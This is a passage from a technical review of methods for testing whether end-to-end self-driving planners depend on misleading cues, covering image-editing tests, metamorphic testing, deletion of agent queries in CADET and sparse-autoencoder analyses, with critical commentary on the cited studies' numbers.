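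Shadows and reflections can also reveal an object after it has been removed from the image. Manalu and colleagues removed the objects mentioned in driving models' reasoning, and asked five people to rate three removal tools on a five-point scale. Two of the tools averaged 3.40 and 3.65. The third, which also erases shadows, reflections and glare, averaged 4.61. The researchers then discarded scenes in which some trace still identified the object, such as the red glow of tail lights after the car was gone. A detector trained to find cars might well miss that glow, so a careful test also needs people to inspect the edited images.

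An object added to a scene may not belong there. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) based their edits on what was already in the picture, and added pedestrians only where a crosswalk was visible.

The last step is to run the policy on both versions of the input with the same speed, route and settings. Some planners, including DiffusionDrive, build a path from random noise, so they can produce different plans for the same image. Yang and colleagues gave DiffusionDrive the same noise in both runs, so any difference between the plans came from the edit.

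### Two distances and a ratio

A plan here is a list of the positions the car intends to occupy, one for every tenth of a second over the next 2.5 seconds. The distance D between two plans is the average gap between their positions at the same moments:

D(X, Y) = average over t of ‖X_t − Y_t‖

Yang and colleagues also made a third version of each frame, in which the pedestrian stays but the picture looks like night. They darkened the image, weakened its colors, tinted it blue and added noise. The detector still found the pedestrian in 89.9% of these images. The three plans give two distances, F for removing the pedestrian and I for changing the light:

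F = D(X_original, X_removed)

I = D(X_original, X_relit)

ratio = average F / average I

In an invented example, a car plans to drive straight on. The table shows its planned distance ahead, in metres, at five moments.

| Version of the frame | 0.5 s | 1.0 s | 1.5 s | 2.0 s | 2.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Pedestrian removed | 2.0 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 8.6 | 10.8 |
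| Relit as night | 2.4 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 12.0 |

The gaps between the first two rows are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 metres, so F is 0.4. The gaps between the first and third rows are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 metres, so I is 1.2. The ratio F / I is 0.4 / 1.2, or about 0.33, so the darker picture moved the plan three times as far as the pedestrian did.

For the six real policies, the ratio ranged from 0.23 to 0.47, and every 95% confidence interval was below 1. On edits the detector had confirmed, the ratio ranged from 0.30 to 0.64.

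F does not depend on whether the plan becomes longer or shorter when the pedestrian is removed. If it had become shorter by the same amounts, F would still be 0.4, even though the policy would then be driving further when someone was in the road.

The size of I depends on how strongly the tester darkens the picture. A milder edit would probably give a smaller I and a higher ratio for the same policy, so a ratio of 1 is not a natural boundary between good and bad policies. The edit is also a filter, not a real night photograph, and it adds no headlights or street lamps, so a policy that copes with real darkness might still respond badly to it.

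A careful driver slows down at night, so a slower plan in the dark could be justified. Three policies instead planned to go faster: DiffusionDrive by 37%, SimLingo by 16% and LTF by 12%. Their plans also passed 0.24 to 0.47 metres closer to the pedestrian. Only DiffusionDriveV2, the policy with the laser scanner, slowed noticeably, by 8%, and it kept more distance.

### Why the test needs two kinds of edit

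A tester needs both edits that should change the plan and edits that should not. If every edit were one that should change nothing, a policy that ignored its cameras would pass, because its plan would never change. A policy that reacted to every change in the image would pass a test that used only edits that should change the plan.

The older methods began with edits to the input that should have little effect on the steering. In metamorphic testing, when engineers do not know the correct output for an input, they check a known relation between the outputs for two inputs. *DeepRoad* (2018) illustrates this with the sine function. A tester who does not know sin(x) can still check that the program's answers satisfy sin(−x) = −sin(x). For a car, the steering angle should stay about the same when testers add rain or fog to the picture.

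Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, applied this idea to three networks that had placed well in a public competition to predict steering angles. They blurred, brightened, shifted and rotated the images and added artificial rain and fog. Since a car can safely steer at slightly different angles, they allowed some tolerance:

(human angle − network's angle on the edited image)² ≤ λ · (network's mean squared error on the original images)

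With λ set to 5, they counted 6,339 errors and, after checking them by hand, judged 130 to be false alarms. One network in artificial fog accounted for 4,112 of the errors, so the total is a poor guide to the other two networks. The count also depends heavily on the tolerance λ. For simple edits, such as blur and brightness, it fell from 23,391 at λ = 1 to 3 at λ = 10. The formula also compares the network's answer with the human's, not with the network's own answer on the original image. A network that was already wrong can therefore fail even if the edit didn't change its answer. Comparing the plans before and after the edit, as the measures F and I do, avoids this.

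Later work applies the same principle with better edits. *DeepRoad* made its edits with a generative adversarial network, an early kind of image generator. *AutoMT* (2025) uses language models to choose a suitable relation for each scene, an image generator to add or replace objects, and a video generator to keep successive frames consistent. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) also combines metamorphic testing with a generative model.

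*Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) used both kinds of edit on forecasting models, which in this case predicted the path of the car that had made the recording. The models' input was a map and a list of road users with their positions and speeds, so the researchers could delete a road user without repairing an image.

Deciding which road users were irrelevant was harder. Five people watched each 20-second recording and marked every road user that influenced the car. The researchers treated a road user as relevant if at least one person marked it, because they preferred keeping an irrelevant road user to deleting a relevant one. On average, 13% of road users counted as relevant. Of these, 24% had been marked by only one person, which shows how uncertain such judgements are.

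Deleting all irrelevant road users changed the forecasting error by an average of 0.07 to 0.23 metres per scene, depending on the model, or 25 to 38% of the original error. These figures measure the size of the change, whether the error rose or fell. With MultiPath++, the error changed by an average of 0.141 metres per scene, but the average error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres because decreases in many scenes offset most of the increases in others. The change was small in most scenes but exceeded a metre in a few.

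The models tested by Roelofs and colleagues distinguished imperfectly between relevant and irrelevant road users, but this became clear only when the two edits being compared were of similar size. Averaged over the models, deleting the irrelevant road users changed the error by 0.131 metres, and deleting the relevant ones changed it by 0.145. There are far more irrelevant road users, so the first edit removed much more of the scene. When equal numbers were deleted from each group, deleting the irrelevant ones changed the error by only 0.051 metres. The night edit of Yang and colleagues has no comparison edit of similar size, because it alters every pixel, whereas removing a pedestrian alters a small part of the picture.

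Roelofs and colleagues suggest several reasons why irrelevant road users matter to the models. In some scenes, the forecast left the road once the other cars were removed, as if the model had been using them instead of the map to work out where the road was. The other cars would then be a spurious feature in the sense used here. Another possible reason is that a street emptied of most of its traffic is unlike anything in the training data. An edit therefore has to produce a scene that could plausibly occur, or the test measures how the model responds to an unfamiliar scene instead of whether it relies on the cue.

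They also point out a problem with deleting one road user at a time. If two pedestrians block the road, removing one should not change the plan, because the other still blocks it. A small F may therefore mean either that the policy ignores pedestrians or that it responded correctly to the remaining one. *Super Agents and Confounders* (2026) measures the influence of surrounding road users with Shapley values, which average the effect of adding one road user over many combinations of the others. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) uses the distinction between relevant and irrelevant road users to judge learned traffic simulators.

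*SparseWAM* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared relevant and irrelevant edits to camera images. The relevant edits removed the vehicle ahead or inserted a pedestrian on an open road, and the irrelevant ones changed the scene to night or rain. Each of the four edits had 400 image pairs. The team measured the change in the image encoder's output, the list of numbers from which a planner works, and divided the average change for the relevant edits by that for the irrelevant ones. Three general-purpose encoders scored 0.19, 0.34 and 0.43, while the encoder the team had trained for driving scored 1.41.

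This shows that training for driving can make an encoder respond more to road users than to weather. It does not show how a plan would change, since a planner may ignore much of what its encoder passes on. (Edits to a policy's internal data are the subject of the next section.)

### Five exams for six policies

The ratio cannot show whether a policy responds too much to light or too little to people. Yang and colleagues therefore used the paired plans to build five measures, which they call exams.

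*Exposure* is the length of the planned path divided by the length of the path the human drove. A policy that plans half as far as the human scores 0.5.

*Hazard sensitivity* covers only cases that need a reaction, meaning those in which the plan made without the pedestrian comes within a metre of where the pedestrian actually went. It combines four measures of safety:

HS = ¼ · [ΔA + ΔC + ΔT + tanh(ΔS / 1 m)]

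A is 1 if the plan avoids a collision and 0 if it does not. C is the smallest gap to the pedestrian in metres, capped at 1. T is the time until the car first comes within a metre, as a share of the 2.5 seconds, and S is the average gap in metres. Each Δ is the value with the pedestrian visible minus the value with the pedestrian removed. Suppose the plan made with the pedestrian removed comes within a metre of the person after 1.5 seconds and then hits them. With the pedestrian visible, the plan passes half a metre away, comes within a metre after 2 seconds, and has an average gap 0.3 metres larger. The four terms are 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.29, which gives a score of about 0.5.

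*Scaling* is the rank correlation between that benefit and the braking needed to stop in time. A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. A good driver should generally respond more strongly as the danger grows.

*Specificity* applies to cases where the car does not need to react to the pedestrian. It equals exp(−D / 0.5 m), where D is the distance between the plans with and without the pedestrian, so it is 1 if the plan does not change. The reference value of 0.8 corresponds to a shift of about 11 centimetres.

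*Lighting* is the ratio of F to I.

The researchers chose the reference values themselves and do not present them as established norms. The table gives the results on the nuScenes frames. Its last two rows show how often the plan would have hit the pedestrian when the car's input speed was 8 metres per second, first with the pedestrian visible and then removed.

| Measure (reference value) | DiffusionDrive | LTF | DiffusionDriveV2 | SimLingo | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-1.5 |
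|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (0.8 to 1.2) | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 2.19 | 1.01 | 1.13 |
| Hazard sensitivity (at least 0.15) | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Scaling (above 0) | −0.28 | −0.13 | 0.23 | −0.22 | −0.18 | −0.23 |
| Specificity (at least 0.8) | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Lighting ratio (above 1) | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Collisions, pedestrian visible (%) | 7.6 | 9.9 | 3.1 | 40.5 | 32.1 | 11.2 |
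| Collisions, pedestrian removed (%) | 9.2 | 10.7 | 6.1 | 36.6 | 29.8 | 11.2 |

No policy reached the reference value for hazard sensitivity. The human drivers' recorded paths scored 0.57 on the same scale, though this comparison is rough because those paths differ from the policies' plans for many reasons besides the pedestrian. Only Alpamayo-1.5 passed on specificity, but its hazard sensitivity was 0.01. Its plan barely changed whether or not the pedestrian was relevant, and a test with only irrelevant pedestrians would not have detected this lack of response to hazards.

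The last two rows suggest that collisions had little to do with whether the policy could see the pedestrian. The two rates differ by less than four percentage points for every policy. Seeing the pedestrian turned a collision into a safe pass about as often as it did the opposite (9 and 5 times for DiffusionDrive, 21 and 30 for SimLingo). Yang and colleagues conclude that DiffusionDrive is safe here because it plans short paths. It may no longer be safe if further training lengthens them.

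Some of these policies were tested on unfamiliar images. SimLingo was trained in the CARLA simulator, and the first three policies in the table were trained on nuPlan recordings, so the researchers had to crop and resize the nuScenes images for them. This difference may have weakened their response to pedestrians, but it is unlikely to explain the whole result, because AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5 were both trained on data that included nuScenes material and still scored 0.02 and 0.01.

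### How often the plan avoided the pedestrian

Yang and colleagues repeated the edits on 246 Singapore scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from nuPlan recordings that scores plans on collisions, progress and staying on the road. SimLingo was the only policy tested outside its training domain. The average F was again smaller than the average I for every policy, including SimLingo.

A response counted as genuine avoidance if the plan shifted by at least half a metre on average and the average gap to the pedestrian grew by at least half a metre. Where a relit version was available, F also had to exceed I. Of the 1,476 combinations of policy and scene, 35 met this standard. In most of the recordings, however, the car was standing still, and the right response to a pedestrian was to stay still.

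To create cases that needed a reaction, the researchers ran every scene again with the car's speed input set to 4 and then 8 metres per second. They kept only the cases in which the plan made without the pedestrian in the input would have come within a metre of that pedestrian. Of these 787 cases, 15 (1.9%) showed genuine avoidance.

Lower thresholds would probably not change the results much, even though the half-metre thresholds exclude a plan that stops 40 centimetres earlier. In the same 787 cases, no policy's median change exceeded 0.03 metres in the gap to the pedestrian or 0.08 metres in planned distance.

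The false speeds are a more serious concern. A policy that receives several successive images could detect that the car was standing still even though its speed input indicated that it was moving. At the recorded speeds alone, the rate was also 1.9%, but that was one case in 53, which is too small a sample to show whether the false speeds affected the result.

The test was also open-loop. On the road, a policy plans again as it gets closer to a pedestrian, and it might brake a second later. These policies hardly adjusted their plans for a pedestrian in recorded frames, but that does not mean they would hit 98% of pedestrians. Tests in re-rendered driving scenes, where the car's movement changes what the cameras see, could show whether a later plan corrects the first.

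The direction of the plan's response mattered as much as its size. At the recorded speeds, the plan moved noticeably in 121 cases, and the gap to the pedestrian grew in 43 of them and shrank in 42. DiffusionDrive reacted rarely but usually in the right direction. SimLingo moved towards the pedestrian in 32 cases and away in 13, yet a test that counted any response to pedestrians as good would have ranked it first.

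### Whether the results hold on other roads

A buyer or an authority may not be able to get this information from a policy's position on a public leaderboard. Yang and colleagues ranked the six policies by how often they stayed at least 1.5 seconds away from the pedestrian in the Singapore scenes. That ranking had a rank correlation of 0.09 with the NAVSIM leaderboard and 0.43 with the nuScenes distance error.

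The leaderboard score depended on the choice of scenes. Over all 783 Singapore scenes in NAVSIM, AutoVLA came first and DiffusionDriveV2 third. Over the 246 scenes with a pedestrian nearby, AutoVLA came fifth and DiffusionDriveV2 last. Almost all the variation in the full score came from whether the plans obeyed the map. The nuScenes error could not show whether a policy had detected the pedestrian, because removing the pedestrian changed the error by at most 0.07 metres.

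Specificity, measured in Boston, predicted the Singapore order better, with a rank correlation of 0.83. But counting planned collisions with pedestrians, without any edits, did almost as well at 0.81. The edits were therefore hardly better at ranking the policies, and they are mainly useful for explaining the ranking. With only six policies, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so these figures are suggestive at best.

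The researchers also pre-registered seven predictions based on the Boston frames, along with the rules for judging them, before they calculated anything for the Singapore frames. Drivers in the two cities keep to opposite sides of the road. Alpamayo-1.5 replaced an earlier version after the predictions were registered, so the results cover only the other five policies.

| Prediction | Result in Singapore | Held? |
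|---|---|---|
| The lighting ratio is below 1 for every policy | Highest upper confidence limit 0.70 | Yes |
| Hazard sensitivity is below 0.15, including its uncertainty | Upper limits of 0.18 and 0.20 for two policies | No |
| The policies keep their order on exposure | Rank correlation 0.90 | Yes |
| The policies keep their order on specificity, with SimLingo lowest | Rank correlation 0.60 | Yes |
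| Over 70% of values stay within their Boston confidence intervals | 60% | No |
| Policies whose plans shift in more different directions under the two edits change less between cities | The opposite, −0.90 | No |
| SimLingo collides most, at nearly the same rate with the pedestrian visible or removed | Gap of 2.7 percentage points | Yes |

The four successes are not equally convincing. The correlation for specificity only just reached the required 0.60, and two unrelated rankings of five policies would agree at least that well in 21 of 120 possible cases. The result for exposure is stronger, since only 5 of the 120 cases would reach its correlation of 0.90. Both sets of frames come from nuScenes, so the test provides little evidence about how the results would carry over to a car with different cameras. Yang and colleagues conclude only that a small test can provide a ranking or a verdict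 for a new place, but not a calibrated value.

The exams needed very different numbers of frames. The researchers estimated these numbers by repeatedly drawing smaller samples from 170 frames that all six policies shared. Fourteen frames were enough to show that the lighting ratio was below 1 for every policy. Fifty-one were enough to show that exposure differed from the human's for the four policies where the difference was large. The ranking of the policies by specificity stabilized within about 40 frames.

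Hazard sensitivity was much harder to measure, because few frames contain a pedestrian who requires a reaction. Showing that it differed from zero would take between 57 and 1,326 frames, depending on the policy. This range excludes SimLingo, whose estimate was almost exactly zero. For four policies, the number needed exceeds the frames available and is therefore an extrapolation. An authority could thus check with few frames whether a change of light disturbs a policy's plan, but would need a much larger collection of dangerous moments to check whether the policy responds to a pedestrian in its path.

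## How can reliance be measured inside the model?

Editing an object out of a camera image takes care and can leave its shadow or the glow of a tail light behind. A tester with access to the network can instead delete the object from the planner's internal data. Planners such as VAD and SparseDrive first detect the objects around the car and represent each one as a vector of numbers called an agent query. A later part of the network, the planning head, turns these vectors into a path. The tester blanks out one vector, runs the planning head again and measures how far the path moves.

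Guo and colleagues built CADET around this operation. It leaves the planner's parameters unchanged. Their audit of a real planner took minutes on a single graphics card because the camera images need processing only once per frame.

### From one deletion to a score

A large shift in the path is not a fault in itself, since a planner ought to depend on the car in front. CADET therefore combines two quantities: how much the plan depends on an object, and whether that object could physically affect the car. The first comes from the deletion:

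r_i = ‖f(Q, e) − f(Q without i, e)‖

influence_i = r_i / (largest r in the frame)

Q is the set of all queries, e is the car's own state, and f is the planner. The second quantity comes from geometry:

plausibility_i = c_i · max(p_i, u_i) · w_i

u_i = 1 − TTC_i / T_max, kept between 0 and 1

Here c is the detector's confidence that the object exists, and p measures how much the object, or its predicted movement, overlaps the strip of road ahead of the car. TTC is the time to collision at present speeds, and T_max is the longest time that counts. The weight w depends on the type of object and is higher for vulnerable road users such as pedestrians. An object is plausible if it is in the way or on a collision course. A mailbox well off the path has p = 0 and u = 0, so its plausibility is zero no matter how often drivers in the training data slowed down beside one. CADET can therefore handle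 cues that never failed in the training data, which comparing recordings cannot expose.

The two quantities give the reliance score:

score_i = influence_i · (1 − plausibility_i) · (1 + λσ_i)

The last factor raises the score if the object's influence varies between environments, such as sun and rain. The variation is σ, and λ sets its weight. A gate then sets the score to zero if the plausibility is 0.6 or more, and CADET flags every object whose score is above 0.5.

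The table shows this calculation, without the last factor, for the average object of each kind in Guo and colleagues' artificial benchmark.

| Object | Influence | Plausibility | Influence × (1 − plausibility) | After the gate | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.79 | Yes |
| Vehicle in or entering the path | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0 | No |
| Billboard | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | No |
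| Tree | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | No |

The billboard's average influence is misleading because the artificial planner brakes for billboards only in the sunny third of the scenes. If their influence is zero in the other scenes, it must be about 0.75 in the sunny ones, which is enough to flag billboards in those scenes.

At these thresholds, the gate changes no verdict unless the last factor applies. An object with a plausibility of 0.6 and the maximum influence of 1 would score only 0.4 even without the gate. This probably explains why moving the gate between 0.4 and 0.8 hardly affected the results.

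The last factor is hard to use because it requires repeated measurements of the same object in different conditions, and a single recorded frame provides only one. Guo and colleagues generated 2,000 objects with made-up values for influence, plausibility and variation. Including the factor raised the share of condition-dependent shortcuts that CADET found from 19% to 77%. Since they chose the values, this confirms that the formula works as designed, but not that real planners behave this way.

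A weakness of the score is that it divides by the largest r, so the most influential object in a frame always gets an influence of 1, even if deleting it moves the path by only a centimetre. On a quiet road lined with parked cars, the score would flag one of them even if the planner hardly reacts to any of them. A tester should therefore look at the raw shift as well as the flag.

### Finding planted shortcuts

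Real recordings don't come with labels for spurious dependences, so Guo and colleagues first tested CADET on their artificial planner, whose shortcuts they knew. The 400 scenes contain about 1,790 objects, and the planner depends spuriously on about 265 of them. In the table, precision is the share of flagged objects that were spurious, and recall is the share of spurious objects that were flagged. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

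| Rule for flagging | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High influence | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Low plausibility | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| CADET | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Influence alone also flags the vehicles and pedestrians for which the planner rightly brakes, while low plausibility alone flags hundreds of trees that the planner ignores. CADET's F1 stayed at 0.90 or above when the researchers added random errors to the positions, speeds and detection confidences. Most of the objects it missed were near the edge of the lane or had only a weak effect on the planner.

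The result is less impressive than it looks from the numbers, because the benchmark and the method are based on the same idea of what "spurious" means. The planted cues are stationary objects, nearly always beside the road, and the plausibility formula gives such objects low scores. The benchmark contains no roadside object that a careful driver should respond to, such as a child standing still on the pavement. That child is outside the car's path and on no collision course, so p and u are both zero, and the extra weight for pedestrians has no effect because it multiplies zero. If a planner slowed down for the child and for little else in the frame, CADET would flag the dependence as spurious.

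Low detector confidence causes a similar problem. Suppose a car is directly ahead, but the detector is only 30% confident of it. With a weight of 1, the car's plausibility cannot exceed 0.3. If its influence is 0.8, its score is at least 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and CADET flags it. Guo and colleagues say the gate guarantees that no physically plausible object is flagged, but this holds only when the formula's plausibility value is correct.

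### A stability score that is perfect by construction

CADET also includes a repair, which deletes the flagged queries while the car is driving and plans again without them. To find out whether the repair works, Guo and colleagues needed a measure of how steady the plan is when irrelevant objects come and go. The obvious choice is

stability = 1 − average change in the plan when the irrelevant objects are deleted

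with the change on a normalized scale, and with "irrelevant" meaning a plausibility below 0.2. They found that this measure can be worthless. Suppose a repair deletes every object with a plausibility below 0.2. The test then deletes the same objects, finds that they are already gone, and leaves the plan as it was. Such a repair scores exactly 1.00 whether or not the planner depended on any of those objects. It did so on all four versions of the artificial planner.

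They replaced the measure with two others. For the first, they delete objects that are stationary and well clear of the lane according to the scene generator's settings. For the second, they insert a new irrelevant object beside the road and compare the plans with and without it, running the complete audit and repair each time. Since the object is new, no repair can have deleted it in advance.

| Objects deleted by the repair | Stability, original measure | Stability, scene settings | Stability, inserted object | Share of objects deleted |
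|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.797 | 0.795 | 0.822 | 0% |
| All with low plausibility | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 67% |
| Those flagged by CADET | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.969 | 13% |

The new measures remove the circularity, but the ranking stays the same. Deleting everything implausible still gives the steadiest plan, but it removes two thirds of the scene, and the artificial planner had never depended on 72% of the deleted objects. The measure based on scene settings is also only partly independent of the plausibility formula, because both use distance from the lane.

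A stability score therefore needs a second measure, just as a test with edited images needs two kinds of edit. Guo and colleagues count how often the plan moves in the right direction when a relevant object changes, for example when the car ahead brakes. It did so in 69% of cases, both with the unmodified planner and with CADET's repair. A repair that instead deleted every highly influential object matched CADET's stability on the insertion test, at 0.97, but reduced the share of correct responses to 17%.

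An official test would have the same weakness. If the rule for choosing the irrelevant objects were public, a manufacturer could filter out those objects before they reached the planner and get a perfect score without changing what the planner had learned. A test that inserts an object is harder to game, but a filter that removes everything beside the road would remove that object too, as the second row of the table shows.

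### SparseDrive on 81 frames

Guo and colleagues audited a real, publicly available planner, SparseDrive, on 81 frames from nuScenes. SparseDrive plans six future positions from six cameras, and its planning head uses the 50 objects that the detector is most confident about. They set one object's vector to zero at a time, 4,016 times in all, and recorded the relative change in the plan.

| Objects deleted, one at a time | Average change in plan |
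|---|---|
| Relevant (plausibility at least 0.6) | 0.046 |
| Irrelevant (plausibility below 0.2) | 0.005 |
| The most influential irrelevant object in each frame | 0.048 |

A relevant object had about 9.5 times the influence of an irrelevant one. Guo and colleagues conclude that SparseDrive mostly depends on the right objects, but that in some frames one irrelevant object moves the plan as much as an average relevant one. The first conclusion seems fair, but the relevance labels came from the plausibility formula, and nobody checked them against the frames. If a child on the pavement was wrongly labelled irrelevant, the planner's caution around the child would count as a fault.

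The second conclusion compares a maximum with an average. Each frame had about 40 irrelevant objects, and the largest of 40 values will usually be far above their average. There were only 64 relevant objects in all 81 frames. The figure of 0.048 shows that, in an average frame, SparseDrive's path moves by about 5% when one particular object off its path disappears, but not that the planner confuses such objects with real hazards. A similar problem affects another comparison in the study, in which the flagged objects had more influence than the relevant ones (0.056 against 0.041), because CADET had picked the flagged objects partly for their high influence, while the relevant ones included both weak and strong cases.

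When Guo and colleagues applied the repair to SparseDrive, the average distance from the human driver's path grew from 0.89 to 0.96 metres, and planned collisions rose from zero to 0.08%. These increases could mean that the repair made the plans slightly worse. Guo and colleagues instead take the small change in distance as further evidence that open-loop error does not reflect what a planner depends on, and they may well be right, given what other researchers found by blanking VAD's cameras. Stability rose from 0.887 to 0.896, but this gain is doubtful because, without known labels, they had to use the original, circular measure.

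Deleting all the irrelevant objects together changed the plan by 0.113 on the normalized scale before the repair and by 0.104 after it. The flagged objects therefore accounted for less than a tenth of SparseDrive's sensitivity to irrelevant objects as a group, which the study doesn't point out. The rest may be spread over many queries, each with too weak an effect to be flagged, a gap that Guo and colleagues say a future version should close. It may also arise because blanking about 40 of the 50 vectors gives the planning head an input unlike anything in its training, much as deleting most of the traffic did in the forecasting experiments of Roelofs and colleagues.

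### What agent queries leave out

Deleting queries can only reveal dependence on things that have a query, and an object that the detector misses has none. The nuScenes detection task covers ten object categories, which do not include mailboxes, so SparseDrive would have no mailbox query to delete even if it had learned to brake for mailboxes. The audit also cannot test dependence on the car's speed, the next point on the route or the light, although speed and route points are among the best-documented misleading cues.

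A shortcut can also arise in the detector, before the planning head. Tang and colleagues give the example of pedestrians who often appear next to strollers in the training data. A detector might learn to use the stroller as evidence for the pedestrian and then miss pedestrians without one. The planning head would still respond properly to every pedestrian the detector reported, so CADET would not reveal the problem.

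The deletion may also be incomplete. In the SparseDrive audit, the researchers computed the detections and the map once and reused them, so any trace of the deleted object in a neighboring vector or the map remained. They also cleared the planner's memory of earlier frames before each test. This made the results repeatable, but the planner would not run that way in a car.

The evidence so far comes from one real planner, 81 frames and open-loop tests. Guo and colleagues work at the research institute of the carmaker Geely, but the planner they audited is not a Geely product. They declare no competing interests. They expect the method to work on UniAD and VAD, which also have agent queries, but haven't tried it.

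### Adding noise to the queries

Tang and colleagues used access to the queries in a cruder way, because they wanted to show that their training method, CausalVAD, had made a planner less dependent on misleading context. The method subtracts from each query the part that the network can predict from a dictionary of typical driving contexts. They added random noise to the vectors that represent road users, or to those that represent the map, and compared the result with VAD-tiny, a small version of VAD. The table gives the results without noise and with the strongest noise.

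| Planner and noisy vectors | Distance from human path, no noise (m) | Distance, strongest noise (m) | Collisions, no noise (%) | Collisions, strongest noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD-tiny, road users | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.44 | 1.87 |
| CausalVAD, road users | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| VAD-tiny, map | 0.74 | 2.35 | 0.44 | 2.37 |
| CausalVAD, map | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.49 |

The test can't prove that the method cuts spurious connections, although Tang and colleagues regard the result as quantitative proof. Noise in a road user's vector damages the legitimate information about that road user along with any misleading context, and a planner that ignored all road users would get a perfect score. CausalVAD also had much of its advantage before the noise was added. With noise in the road users' vectors, its collisions rose by a factor of 3.5, compared with 4.3 for VAD-tiny.

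They also gave both planners false speeds, as Li and colleagues had done with VAD. With the speed set to zero, the distance from the human path grew about ninefold for both, from 0.74 to 6.94 metres for VAD-tiny and from 0.54 to 4.80 for CausalVAD. Their distances differed clearly only at an absurd speed of 100 metres per second, when they were 18.31 and 6.01 metres. It is unclear what the test changed in VAD-tiny, because the study's supplement describes that planner as having no inputs about the car's own motion. These tests compare the two planners' robustness. They don't locate the object or cue that either one depends on, which deleting single queries can do.

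### Sparse autoencoders

Many planners compress the scene, the car's motion and the route into one vector before they choose a path. No part of that vector belongs to a particular object, and a single number in it may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that tries to rewrite such a vector x in terms that people can interpret. It turns x into a list z, in which only a few entries may differ from zero at a time, and then rebuilds x from that list:

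x ≈ D z, with at most k non-zero entries in z

Training adjusts D and the rule for computing z so that the rebuilt vector is as close as possible to the original. Because only k entries can be active at once, each entry tends to specialize. Researchers look at the scenes in which an entry is largest and name it accordingly, for example "car ahead". The name reflects only a correlation, so to test what the entry does, they can set it to zero or increase it, rebuild the vector, and run the rest of the planner on the result.

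In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) applied this to two planners, GTRS and iPad. GTRS suits the purpose because it gives every candidate path separate scores for progress, collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic lights and so on. Motzkus and Bernhard placed the autoencoder just before these scores, replaced one entry at a time with its average value, and measured how much each score changed.

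Several entries were active when a vehicle was ahead. They strongly affected the collision scores of paths that led into that vehicle, as they should, but they also affected the traffic-light score. Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that the planner has learned to treat a close vehicle in front as a sign of a traffic light, since cars often queue at lights. Their intervention confirms that the entries influence the score, but their explanation, though plausible, is still a guess. Giving the planner scenes with a queue but no traffic light would test it directly. A change in one score also may not change which path the planner chooses.

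In a further experiment, they set three entries to zero permanently. They chose one because it lowered several of the scores, and the other two because they were closely correlated with it.

| NAVSIM measure (higher is better) | With autoencoder | Three entries set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Staying on the road | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
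| Obeying traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |

The planner drove better overall and more slowly. This shows that the three entries affected its driving, but Motzkus and Bernhard never established what the entries represented, so the improvement is not evidence that they encoded a spurious cue. A planner that was only more cautious would score about the same. Setting three randomly chosen entries to zero would have been a useful comparison.

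The autoencoder also changes the planner under study. GTRS scored 0.524 without the autoencoder and 0.496 with it, because rebuilding the vector loses some information. The entries also depend on the researchers' settings. Single entries tracked the car's speed, acceleration and route command better when the autoencoder had 256 entries than when it had 1,024, which scattered the same information across several entries. Larger autoencoders also seemed more likely to memorize particular drives.

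In one of their simplest tests, the researchers removed the rear camera's image from iPad's input, and none of the entries changed. The planner had apparently learned to do without that camera, and anyone with access to the inputs could have discovered this without an autoencoder.

### Naming an entry and testing what it does

Gagvani and colleagues trained their autoencoders on a small planner of their own, which uses one front camera, the car's past motion and a route instruction. Of the 384 entries they examined, 161 fell into four groups whose entries tended to be active together. The groups corresponded to driving straight slowly, driving straight fast, turning left and turning right. The researchers could recover the route instruction with 98.3% accuracy from the most active group alone. This suggests that the autoencoder preserves information, but the result is not very surprising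 because the planner had received the instruction as an input.

They then measured how much the camera contributes by combining each of 9,000 images with three route instructions and two past motions, one for a stationary car and one for a car driving at about 6 metres per second. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the internal vector's entries, and the image in combination with the other inputs accounted for 18.5%. The remaining two thirds did not depend on the image. This fits the earlier evidence that planners rely on the car's motion, but the exact share depends on the chosen inputs. The image's share would have been larger if the two past motions had been more alike. The figures also describe the internal vector, and the path may depend on some parts of it more than on others.

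To connect the entries to things in the scene, Gagvani and colleagues edited images so that a green light turned red or a stop sign or pedestrian appeared, and noted which entries responded. They then increased each of the most responsive entries without editing the image and checked whether the planner braked. If an entry that responds to red lights also makes the car stop, the two effects should agree. The effects agreed in direction in 61% of cases, where chance would give about 50%, and the correlation between their sizes was 0.172. The researchers describe the relation as consistently positive and moderate, but "weak" would be a better word than "moderate", because a correlation of 0.172 accounts for about 3% of the variation.

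Some entries do control the car reliably. Increasing entry 137 made the planner brake harder in all 64 scenes in which that entry was most active. But the entry belongs to the group that is active when the car is driving straight and fast, so an auditor who had named it after those scenes would have missed its effect on braking. This problem is general. For 270 entries, Gagvani and colleagues compared the correlation between an entry and the car's behavior with the effect of increasing that entry. The directions agreed for only 57% of entries for braking and 40% for the path's curvature.

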